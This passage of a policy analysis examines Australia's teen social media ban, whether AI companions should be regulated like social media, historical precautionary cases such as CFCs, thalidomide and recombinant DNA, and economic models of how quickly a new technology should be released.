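This test could reliably detect only a very large effect. The researchers planned for 450 participants, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 45 percentage points in daily use. They could easily have missed an effect half that size. The comparison may also understate the law's effect if 16-year-olds use social media less once their 15-year-old friends have left. The small falls that eSafety measured are better evidence of the law's effect than the lack of a difference between the two age groups.

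*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), a third survey, looked at why so few teenagers had left the banned platforms. It found that 64% of Australian 14- and 15-year-olds had used one in the past week, compared with 87% of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would have used them as much as the older group without the ban, about 27% of potential users were complying. The true figure is uncertain because younger teenagers might have used social media less anyway. Using American 14- and 15-year-olds as the comparison raises the estimate to 35%.

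On average, the banned teenagers said they would comply only once 68% of their peers did, but they believed that only 30% were complying. They also thought that compliers were less popular. Compliers reported more time with family and less pressure to check their phones, but also more boredom and more trouble keeping up with friends.

Bursztyn and colleagues used these answers to predict what would happen next. Suppose 27 of 100 teenagers have quit, but only 20 of them are content to stay off when 27 have quit. The other seven return, which leaves fewer friends offline, so a few more return. This stops only when the number who have quit equals the number content to stay off, which the researchers estimated at about 15 in 100. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), a revised version of the paper, reports that compliance had dropped to about 5% two months after the first survey.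 Two of the researchers own shares in a company that develops digital wellness tools and could benefit if governments looked beyond bans, but the company had no part in the research.

The law had so little effect partly because of peer pressure, but also because it was weakly enforced. Of the children in eSafety's survey who still had accounts after three months, half said that a platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 37% said that their account already listed them as 16 or older. Only 7% had used a VPN, software that hides where a user is. Most of these children had little need to get around the law, because nobody had yet enforced it against them. eNCA's *Australia teen social media ban has little impact* (2026) reports that Anika Wells, the communications minister, blamed "big tech" for failing to obey. An editorial summarised by the BMJ Group, which published the study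 by Barnes and colleagues, also warned against judging the policy before companies had carried it out properly.

Enforcement has become stricter since then. In June 2026 the government said it would double the maximum fine, according to The Straits Times' *Australia toughens kids' social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms* (2026). By December Meta had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to under-16s, according to the newspaper's *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

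Meta's figure is surprisingly large. Australia has about two million children aged 10 to 15, and before the law 22% of those in eSafety's survey had an active Instagram account and 12% had an active Facebook account. That implies fewer than 700,000 accounts in regular use, so many of the accounts Meta removed were probably duplicates, dormant accounts or new ones children opened after losing the first. The number of removals is a poor measure of how many children have stopped using the platforms.

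The law also seems to have unintentionally made parents less aware of their children's social media use. Among parents whose children used social media, the share who did not know about it rose from 23% to 33%. Some children may have started hiding their use, and some parents may have assumed that the law had ended it. Either way, a child who has trouble online may be less likely to get help from a parent.

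### How to intervene late

The collective trap makes partial enforcement a poor compromise. A tax on sugary drinks does some good even if only a tenth of people drink less, because each of them benefits separately, but a social media ban that only a tenth of teenagers obey cuts those teenagers off from their friends. A government that acts late on such a product has to get whole groups of friends to leave at once, which requires either very effective age checks or wide agreement among families.

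Bursztyn and colleagues suggest several ways to do this, including setting bans by school year instead of by birthday, so that classmates lose access together. Sunstein, interviewed in Harvard University's *Would social media ban for children work here* (2026), proposes campaigns in which popular teenagers say they are happier offline, or in which families agree to stay off together. Nobody has yet tested these ideas on a national scale, and teenagers quickly recognize government messaging, which could make the campaigns less persuasive.

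Another option is to change the product, as California's law on addictive features does. If a platform turns off autoplay and endless scrolling for all under-16s, no child has to leave and lose touch with friends. The platform still has to identify the under-16s, but a child who evades the age check gains only a more distracting app, so peers have less reason to follow. But such a law does little to reduce harms from the content itself or from comparison with other people.

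A late ban may also work better for children who have not yet joined. Between eSafety's two surveys, the share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, and the share who thought children without it were missing out fell from 43% to 36%. Parents also felt less pressure to allow what other parents allowed, and this change was clearer among parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. News coverage may explain part of the shift. But if the shift lasts, a child who was ten when the law began could reach 14 in a class where fewer friends have accounts. The main effect in Australia would then appear around 2030, so a verdict based on today's 15-year-olds would be premature.

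An age limit of 16 would still have been much easier to introduce in 2006, when Facebook was about to admit the general public and few younger teenagers had friends on it. But legislators may not have had good enough reason to introduce one. They had no causal evidence of harm then, and a strict limit would also have kept out teenagers who benefited, such as gay teenagers in small towns who found friends online.

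### Are AI companions the next social media?

Bernstein argues that governments missed a brief chance to shape social media and now have the same chance with AI companions, but must take it quickly. Demanuele and Arai of the University of Toronto make a similar case in *AI companions*. Much of the comparison holds. Many companion apps, like social media platforms, earn more when people spend longer on them, and Meta offers both kinds of product. Both spread among teenagers before governments had rules for them, and in both cases the companies hold most of the data researchers need.

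Bernstein's claim that companions are not yet a mainstream part of youth culture is harder to accept. She herself cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a child safety group, in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. The survey defined companions broadly, but the chance to act before teenagers adopt them has largely passed.

Evidence has arrived sooner for chatbots than it did for social media. Allcott's experiment began 14 years after Facebook opened, and Kirk and colleagues started their trials less than three years after ChatGPT's release. Governments also have stronger grounds for holding chatbot companies responsible. Section 230 protects a platform from lawsuits over what other people post, but a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system, so the law may protect the company much less.

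The comparison with social media fails most clearly on the collective trap. Demanuele and Arai observe that social media makes people crave attention from other people, while a companion makes them crave attention from the system. They see this as a reason to worry more. But a companion is worth as much to a teenager whose friends don't use it, so the $87 difference that Bursztyn and his co-authors found for TikTok would probably be close to zero for most companions. If companions are harmful, a restriction that reached only a third of teenagers could therefore still help that third, and it would not break down just because their friends ignored it. This could change if companies build companions into group chats, or if talking about one's AI partner becomes part of fitting in at school.

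Companions may also be harder than social media to regulate late, because their use is less visible. A child with a social media account posts, comments and appears in friends' feeds, but a child can talk to a chatbot for months without anybody knowing, as Bernstein points out. Parents and teachers therefore have less chance to notice a problem or enforce a rule.

Losing an AI companion also differs from losing a social media account, because the child can't reach the companion on another app. When Australian children lost an account, they could still reach their friends elsewhere. The share who used messaging services at least daily rose from 41% to 52% between eSafety's two surveys, while their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly.

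## When has early intervention worked, and when was it a mistake?

Early action has tended to work where people outside the industry could examine the evidence and where officials could change the rule afterwards. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed ideal for refrigerators because they were neither poisonous nor flammable, but they turned out to destroy the ozone layer. The American government limited them four years after the first warnings, whereas it took about fifty years to limit lead in petrol. Early action also worked when the United States refused to approve the drug thalidomide, and in the first years of genetic engineering. Other early measures, such as Britain's speed limits for road locomotives, probably did more harm than good.

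### A weak treaty that grew stronger

By the early 1970s, manufacturers were using CFCs in spray cans, air conditioners and foam as well as refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs are stable enough to drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so it can destroy up to 100,000 ozone molecules, according to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2012). With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer. All this was still a hypothesis, since nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

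American shoppers and companies reacted before the government did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other brands followed. Emissions from sprays had fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million by the time the federal ban on most CFC sprays began in October 1978, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Switching was easy because other propellants cost less. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that Mexico's aerosol industry led a similar change there for the same reason.

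The spray ban also reduced the pressure for further regulation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the public lost interest once CFCs were gone from spray cans. In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences had predicted a 16% loss of ozone, the EPA proposed restricting other uses of CFCs. But the academy then lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4%, and DuPont, the largest producer, stopped funding research on substitutes. By the mid-1980s, growing use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the reduction from sprays.

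British scientists revived the issue in May 1985 by reporting that ozone over Antarctica had thinned drastically every spring since at least 1981. No model had predicted this, and nobody had yet proved that CFCs were the cause. DuPont nevertheless backed global limits in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute this largely to money. The spray ban had left American factories with spare capacity and poor profits, whereas substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. Customers would pay that only if governments limited CFCs. Ethyl had no such reason to give up lead in 1925, because anybody with a still could make the substitute, alcohol.

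Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Its terms were modest. The original text in UNEP's *Article 2* required each country to freeze its consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20% from July 1993 and by 50% from July 1998. For halons, a group of gases used in fire extinguishers, it required only a freeze.

Those cuts would not have saved the ozone layer. But the negotiators also required experts to review the evidence at least every four years, and let the member countries tighten the limits without waiting for every parliament to ratify each change. If the countries could not agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of total consumption could decide, and the decision would bind every member after six months. The countries tightened the limits six times between 1990 and 2007. In 1987 they had thought halons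 too important to cut, but within five years they agreed to end production in rich countries by 1994.

By 2017, countries had phased out 99% of the chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol. *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Hammitt, 2009) cites an EPA analysis in which the benefit of fewer fatal skin cancers alone far exceeded the cost to the United States. Hammitt also thinks it helped that only a few firms, mostly in industrial countries, made CFCs.

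The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades, and scientists expect recovery to take until about the middle of the century. The ozone hole also varies from year to year, so a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, but Euronews' *How the polar vortex helped close one of the largest-ever ozone holes* (2026) reports that the 2026 hole was close to a record size.

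### An incomplete application

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative sold in West Germany since 1957. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and it could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency, thought Merrell's evidence was poor. In November she told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, and she did so again when Merrell sent more. A few months later she read a letter in a British medical journal about patients who had developed nerve damage while taking the drug. She then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, and Merrell had none.

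In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and its German maker withdrew it within days. Doctors estimate that it harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA knew of 17 in the United States. Some of their mothers had taken tablets that the drug company Merrell had given to doctors for trials.

Kelsey had no evidence of birth defects when she first turned the application back, but she did not need any because the law required the company to show that the drug was safe. M. Touart had proposed a similar rule for leaded petrol in 1925, but he wanted conclusive proof. The FDA's version was workable because it asked only for adequate tests. Congress passed the law in 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people.

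Requiring approval before sale has drawbacks too, and they are harder to see. If the wait delays a useful drug, nobody can name the patients who died because of it, the way they could name the children whom thalidomide harmed. In 1962 Congress required companies to show that their drugs worked, as well as that they were safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling them. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. But new drugs had also become scarcer in Britain, where the rules were looser, so the law can't explain the whole fall.

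The refusal was reversible. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict precautions against its use in pregnancy.

### A pause in the laboratory

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of work: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. Nobody is known to have broken the pause.

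About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. For riskier work, researchers would use better-sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines that were binding on the scientists it funded.

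In one later test of the danger, researchers fed mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, and the mice did not catch the virus. The National Institutes of Health began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. The FDA approved human insulin made by altered bacteria in 1982, so the pause had not held the technology back for long.

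It is less clear that the pause prevented any harm. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided that the danger was imaginary. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats the episode as a possible success, but concedes that the risk assessment may have been little more than a ritual and the scientists may have been lucky. Its explanation of why control was easy is more convincing. The researchers were few, knew one another and depended on public money, and there was hardly any industry yet to object. The organisers had also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes, on which agreement would have been much harder.

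### Walking pace

Steam engines that hauled loads on British roads were heavy, damaged the surface and frightened horses. In 1861 Parliament limited them to 10 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns. In 1865 it reduced the limits to 4 and 2, and required a person to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. It dropped the national requirement for the flag in 1878, but still required someone to walk in front.

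Parliament had applied these rules to any vehicle that moved without animal power, so when light petrol cars arrived from Germany and France, their drivers broke the law if they went faster than a brisk walk. Parliament did not exempt light vehicles until 1896, about ten years after Karl Benz built his first car.

The British rules probably did more harm than good, at least for cars, though nobody has a good estimate. France and Germany had car industries before Britain did, but British firms could not have lost more than about a decade of sales, and few people anywhere bought cars before 1896. Parliament's main mistake was to write a rule for one machine so broadly that it covered another that did not yet exist, and then to leave it in place. A law that defined chatbots by their ability to hold a conversation could likewise cover products that do not exist yet.

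### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution argue that needless regulation is common. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the risk did not exist.

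Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions. In 28, the risk was real; these include the destruction of the ozone layer, which a book published in 1994 dismissed. In another 32, scientists had not settled the question, and in 11, governments had never regulated the suspected danger. In seven, critics had looked at only one of several risks. The other six were trade-offs in which reducing one risk increased another.

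The most damaging of the four false alarms began in January 1976, when 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new swine flu and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," he said later. The government had vaccinated about 40 million people when doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease that can cause paralysis. It was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people, and by mid-December there were reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. Officials stopped the programme, and there was no epidemic.

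One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the flu reappeared. The committee never properly discussed this. The director of the federal Center for Disease Control wanted to act at once and had some reason to hurry. In 1957, the flu had spread widely before doctors had used more than about a quarter of the vaccine. Stockpiling would also have been risky, but it would have let the government wait for evidence before injecting anyone. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was clearly wrong, given what officials knew at the time.

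The other three false alarms were less deadly. In 1977 American regulators required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but the mechanism does not seem to operate in people. They also held back the irradiation of food to kill germs. In 1971 they encouraged farmers to plant extra maize to offset losses from a blight, which returned much more weakly than expected.

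Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If half of the 32 unsettled risks proved harmless, and governments had regulated them, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 20. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, raised a related objection to the first version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He argued that its criteria counted many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

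The definition also leaves out a common kind of mistake, in which a government responds to a real but small risk with a rule that does far more harm than the risk would. Steam engines on roads were dangerous, so the Locomotive Acts would not count as a false alarm under this definition.

Hansen and Tickner suggest that officials can catch false alarms quickly, whereas the damage from missed warnings lasts. Officials did recognise swine flu as a false alarm within a season, but other precautions lasted much longer. The saccharin warning stayed on packets until 2000, and the FDA, which withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, did not allow irradiated spices until 1983.

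A different list has a much higher rate of error. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who checked 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. This doesn't contradict the four in 88, because Mazur counted warnings whether or not a government acted on them. Judging by his count, though, a regulator who acted on every prominent warning would often be wrong. He also found that warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised institution than from officials or campaigners, and that the amount of publicity made no difference.

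### Comparing the cases

| Case | First credible warning | First binding action | Substitutes | Producers | Who held the data | Could the rule be revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1922 | Local bans in 1924; federal rules in the 1970s | Yes, but dearer or scarcer | One seller at first | Mainly the industry | Yes, but companies fought the changes in court |
| CFCs | 1974 | US spray ban, 1978; treaty, 1987 | Cheap for sprays, costly for cooling | Few; DuPont made about a quarter | University and government scientists, with output figures from industry | Yes, by a vote of member countries |
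| Thalidomide (US) | Nerve damage, 1960; birth defects, 1961 | Application turned back, 1960 | Other sedatives | One applicant | The company, which had to submit it | Yes; approved for another use in 1998 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | Voluntary pause, 1974; US funding rules, 1976 | Weakened bacteria and safer experiments | A small group of laboratories | The researchers, who published it | Yes; relaxed from 1978 |
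| Road locomotives (Britain) | Fatal boiler explosion, 1834 | 1861 | Horses and railways | Many engineering firms | Anyone could see the hazard | Only by Parliament; changed in 1865, 1878 and 1896 |
| Social media | About 2011, on weak evidence | US privacy law, 1998; Australian age limit, 2025 | Few while friends remain | A few large platforms | Mainly the platforms | Yes, but the American age of 13 has lasted since 1998 |

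With only six cases, almost any pattern in the table could be a coincidence. Still, some popular explanations fit the cases badly. Early warnings were not enough, since lead had them before it went on sale. Lead also had substitutes, but who would profit from them mattered more than whether they existed. Having few producers helped in some ways and hurt in others. Ethyl could stop all sales of leaded petrol in a day, but it could also dominate the research for forty years.

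The cases differ more clearly in who had access to the evidence. Any laboratory with the right instruments could measure CFCs in the air, and Merrell had to give Kelsey its data. Robert Kehoe, however, worked for the company whose product he was studying. Social media platforms decide what most researchers can see, and chatbot companies have much the same control.

Being able to revise a rule seems to matter whether the rule starts out too weak or too strict. Officials strengthened the ozone treaty after a scheduled review and loosened the DNA guidelines after new experiments, both within a few years. The Locomotive Acts show that the legal power to revise a rule is not enough. Parliament could have changed the speed limit in any year, but it was not required to review the evidence, and its first revision made the rule worse.

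The ozone case may also make early action on chatbots look more promising than it is. Scientists could use chemistry to estimate the damage from CFCs before it happened, but any damage from a chatbot depends on how people respond to it.

### A biased sample

All six cases are famous, which distorts the comparison. People remember disasters that a government failed to prevent, and they remember rescues when they can see what would otherwise have happened. Kelsey is a hero because dozens of other countries let companies sell thalidomide. If those countries had also refused it in 1960, nobody would have learned that it caused birth defects, and her refusal would look like a routine delay.

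Mistakes that drew little attention are even harder to find. Historians seldom write about a firm that drops a product because of a needless rule, or about one that drops a dangerous product. Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases are also biased, because most came from a few authors who were arguing that governments regulate too much. The list can show that these authors were often wrong about particular cases, but not what share of all precautionary rules were mistakes.

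To estimate that share, a researcher would have to list all the precautionary rules from a given period without knowing how they turned out, and then follow each one. Mazur's study comes closest, because another researcher, Edward Lawless, had chosen its 31 cases by 1977, before scientists had settled many of them. But Lawless chose public controversies, so his list omits the warnings that nobody noticed.

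## Is it better to wait, to release and learn, or to limit the speed of release?

Economists have used models to study how long a government should wait before it allows a new technology. In a model, they can change one assumption at a time, whereas nobody can rerun a historical case with a different decision. The results depend mostly on whether people learn about harm as time passes or only through use, and on whether they can undo a release that goes wrong. Waiting is best if knowledge comes with time and a release is permanent, while releasing quickly is best if knowledge comes only from use and a release is easy to undo. Some suspected harms of emotionally engaging AI fit neither description, because they would appear only after many people had used it for many years. For those harms, the best theoretical case is for limiting the speed of release.

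### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) introduced the central idea. They showed that a choice people can't undo becomes less attractive when better information will arrive later.

Suppose a government can dam a valley. The dam will bring a net benefit of 10 if the valley is ordinary, but a net harm of 8 if it holds a species found nowhere else. The two are equally likely, and biologists will know the answer in a year. Building now is worth 1 on average, so a government that ignored the coming news would build. If it waits a year, the delay does a harm of 1, but it can find out first and build only if the valley is ordinary. Waiting is therefore worth 4 on average (half of 10, minus 1).

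Economists call the advantage of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Here that value is 4, which is half the loss of 8 that the government can now avoid and more than the cost of the delay. If the government could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, it would have much less reason to wait.

The same reasoning can favour delaying regulation, because the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. If a government makes every chatbot company build an age-checking system and chatbots then prove harmless, the companies can't get their money back. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect also doesn't hold when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

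The dam example also assumes that the biologists learn about the valley whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning" and pointed out that Fisher's earlier paper with Arrow had relied on it. If the only way to find out what a dam does is to build one, nobody learns anything by waiting a year. Economists now disagree about whether the same assumption holds for AI.

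### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector, such as schools, banks or hospitals, can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster will happen at an unpredictable time, and every sector still using the technology will then suffer damage each year. Some sectors will be able to switch back, but others will be stuck. Their example is secondary schools, which may be unable to remove language models even after it becomes clear that pupils are learning less.

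Let p be the probability that the technology is dangerous, given that no disaster has happened yet. Let r be the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it were dangerous. Then p changes over time as follows:

dp/dt = −r p (1 − p)

Each quiet year is mild evidence of safety, so p falls. In the main example, p starts at 20% and r is 5% a year, so p is about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40.

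A sector should switch to the new technology when this condition holds:

N − O > p r s [O/(ρ − g) + (D − N)/(ρ − h)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, p times r is the yearly chance of a disaster, and s is the chance that the sector will be stuck if one happens. The bracket contains the loss from being stuck. Its first term is the present value of the old technology's lost future output, which would have grown at rate g and is discounted at rate ρ. The second term is the present value of the yearly damage D minus what the new technology would still produce, both of which grow at the new technology's rate, h.

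Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that a faster-growing technology should sometimes be adopted more slowly. In their figures, ρ is 4%, g is 2% and s is one half. Suppose that in year 40 a sector has an O of 100 and would suffer damage of three times N. If the new technology's output has grown by 2.6% a year, N is 127. Switching gains the sector 27 a year, against an expected loss of 19, so it should switch. If output has grown by 3.8% a year, N is 205 and the gain is 105, but the expected loss is 172, so the sector should wait. Across the whole economy, the slower-growing technology should take about 40 years to reach every sector, and the faster-growing one almost 60.

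This result holds only if the damage is both large and very long-lasting. With growth of 3.8% and a discount rate of 4%, damage loses only 0.2% of its weight for each year further into the future, so more than half of the weighted total lies over 300 years away. Few governments would regulate chatbots on the basis of damage that distant. The result also reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, because faster growth then justifies faster adoption.

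Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. This is plausible for a companion that becomes better at holding a user's attention. But Keeman and Keeman's tests suggest that capability can also reduce harm, since GPT-5-mini detected crises better than the older GPT-4o.

Their argument about private firms depends less on the distant future. Firms bear only part of the damage, so they switch to the new technology too early. They may also switch in the wrong order, if they bear the least damage from the uses that harm society most. A single tax on all uses can delay the switch but can't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest barring the most dangerous uses until the risk looks low enough, while leaving the others free. For chatbots, that could mean allowing AI companions for adults before allowing them for teenagers.

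### Learning from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about a technology just as quickly when nobody uses it as when everybody does. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected to this assumption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he assumes instead that harm becomes visible only through use. A Pennsylvania health official had made the same point about leaded petrol in 1925.

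Gans's model has two periods. In the first, a planner who wants the best for society chooses x, the share of the population that gets the technology. If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out before the second period with probability x. Releasing it to half the population therefore gives a 50% chance of discovering the harm, and releasing it to everyone makes discovery certain. If the planner finds no harm, they become more confident that the technology is safe.

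Suppose a chatbot brings a benefit of 1 per period if everybody uses it, and does damage of 4 if it is harmful. A payoff in the second period counts for 0.9 as much as one in the first. If the planner cannot expect to learn anything, they compare the benefit of 1 with the expected damage of 4p, where p is the probability of harm, and release the chatbot to everybody if p is below 0.25.

Suppose that the planner can learn from use and can withdraw the chatbot. A full release is worth 1 − 4p in the first period. In the second, the planner keeps the chatbot only if it is harmless, which adds 0.9(1 − p). The total is 1.9 − 4.9p, which is positive when p is below about 0.39. At a p of 0.3, for example, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second, so the possibility of learning leads the planner to release a chatbot that would otherwise look too risky. A partial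 release would do worse, because it would delay the benefits and might miss the harm.

If users can't give the chatbot up, a warning protects only the people who don't have it yet. There are three possible outcomes in the second period:

- The chatbot is harmless, everybody uses it, and society gains 1.
- It is harmful and a warning has come. The share x who already use it are stuck, and society loses 3x.
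- It is harmful but no warning has come. The planner releases it to everybody, and society loses 3.

Adding the first period, the expected payoff is:

x(1 − 4p) + 0.9[(1 − p) − 3p(1 − x + x²)]

This is highest when x = (1 − 1.3p)/(5.4p), or at a full release if the formula gives more than 1. The planner therefore releases the chatbot to everybody only if p is below about 0.15. At a p of 0.2, the best release covers 68.5% of people and is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for a full release and 0.18 for none. The best share falls to about 41% when p reaches 0.286. Beyond that point even the best partial release has a negative expected payoff, so the planner releases nothing. (The January 2024 draft prints formulas that would put the upper limits at 0.61 for a reversible release and 0.33 for an irreversible one, but these don't follow from its own payoffs.)

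| Probability of harm | Best release with no learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 68.5% |
| 0.27 | 0% | 100% | 44.5% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more cautious. But when p is 0.27, a planner who expects more harm than good should still release the chatbot to some people, because what the planner would learn is worth the expected loss.

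Gans calls the kind of learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning" because it needs no users. Suppose a laboratory has an even chance of discovering the harm during the first period, however many people use the chatbot. When p is 0.2, each extra unit of irreversible release gains 0.2 now and loses 0.27 later, so the planner should release nothing yet. If knowledge came from use instead, with the same benefit, damage and probability of harm, the best release would be 68.5%.

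The Economic Policy paper *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* argues that a pause is useful only if somebody learns something during it. Gans doubts that laboratories can learn enough about technologies that interact with human behaviour. For instance, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once everybody uses it.

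### A small release first

Gans's case for large releases depends on the questionable assumption that a release to 1% of the population has only a 1% chance of revealing a harm. Many harms would show up with far fewer users. Kirk and colleagues detected growing attachment with about 2,000 people. Even ruling out a harm that affects 1 user in 100,000 takes 300,000 people, which is less than 0.04% of ChatGPT's users.

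If a release to 1% of people were certain to reveal any harm, the planner's best choice would change. At a p of 0.2, an irreversible release to that 1% would be worth about 0.72, compared with 0.43 for the release to 68.5%. The smaller release would still be worth doing if p were 0.9, since so few people would be stuck with a bad product. In a newspaper-style commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) also proposed more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in AI development.

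*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) makes the most developed case for starting small. It proposes a regulatory sandbox, which is a supervised trial before wider release. The regulator first either permits full release or limits the product to a set number of test users. It then uses the results to approve the product for everybody or order its withdrawal. Haven Emerson's plan to test leaded petrol in selected garages was an early version of such a sandbox.

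In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a trial with n users produces useful information with probability (n/k)^a, where k is the number of users that guarantees it and a is less than 1. If a is one half, a quarter of k gives an even chance. Early test users therefore add more information than later ones, and some testing is always worthwhile when the regulator thinks a product too risky for full release, though the model leaves out the fixed cost of running a trial. The best trial size depends on the ratio of the future benefit of acting on the results to the net harm the regulator expects from each test user. If a is one half and this ratio doubles, the trial should be four times as large, up to k users.

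Economists usually prefer to tax a harm or make the company pay for it afterwards. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this works if the company and the regulator agree about the risk. But developers are often more optimistic than regulators. Suppose a chatbot would earn its maker $10 million, but the maker will have to pay $50 million if it proves harmful. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 30%, which makes the expected bill $15 million. The maker puts it at 5%, expects to pay $2.5 million, and releases the chatbot.

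A tax based on the regulator's own estimate would bring the trial closer to the right size, but not all the way, because a developer who expects good news overvalues the trial. To correct for this, the regulator would need to know what each developer believes. Developers would then exaggerate their worries, since a worried developer would pay less tax.

A limit on the number of users avoids this problem. Every developer that is more optimistic than the regulator will want at least as many test users as the regulator allows, so the regulator can set the limit without knowing any developer's private beliefs. Approval before release also helps when the harm could exceed what a company can pay.

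Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability, which makes companies pay for harm afterwards, works better than restrictions in many situations. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability can work well if developers know much more than regulators, the two sides roughly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce the payments. Courts would find it hard to enforce payments for a harm such as a teenager's slowly weakening friendships, because it would be difficult to trace to one company.

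### Harms that users don't foresee

Guerreiro and colleagues also consider harm that a product does to its own users. If users expect the harm, they pay less for the product, which gives the company some reason to fix the problem. Suppose an AI companion is worth $20 a month to a user but will do $8 of harm by crowding out human friends. A user who knows this will pay at most $12, but one who doesn't will pay $20, so the company loses nothing by leaving the problem alone.

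This widens the gap between the company's interests and society's more than harm to bystanders does. The company suffers a little from a more divided or distrustful society, but not at all when its users misjudge their own interests. The best policy is still a limited trial followed by a decision.

Emotionally engaging AI seems to fit this part of the model well. Some participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which is hard to explain if people judge a product's value to them accurately. A trial of such AI should therefore measure users' well-being as well as their satisfaction.

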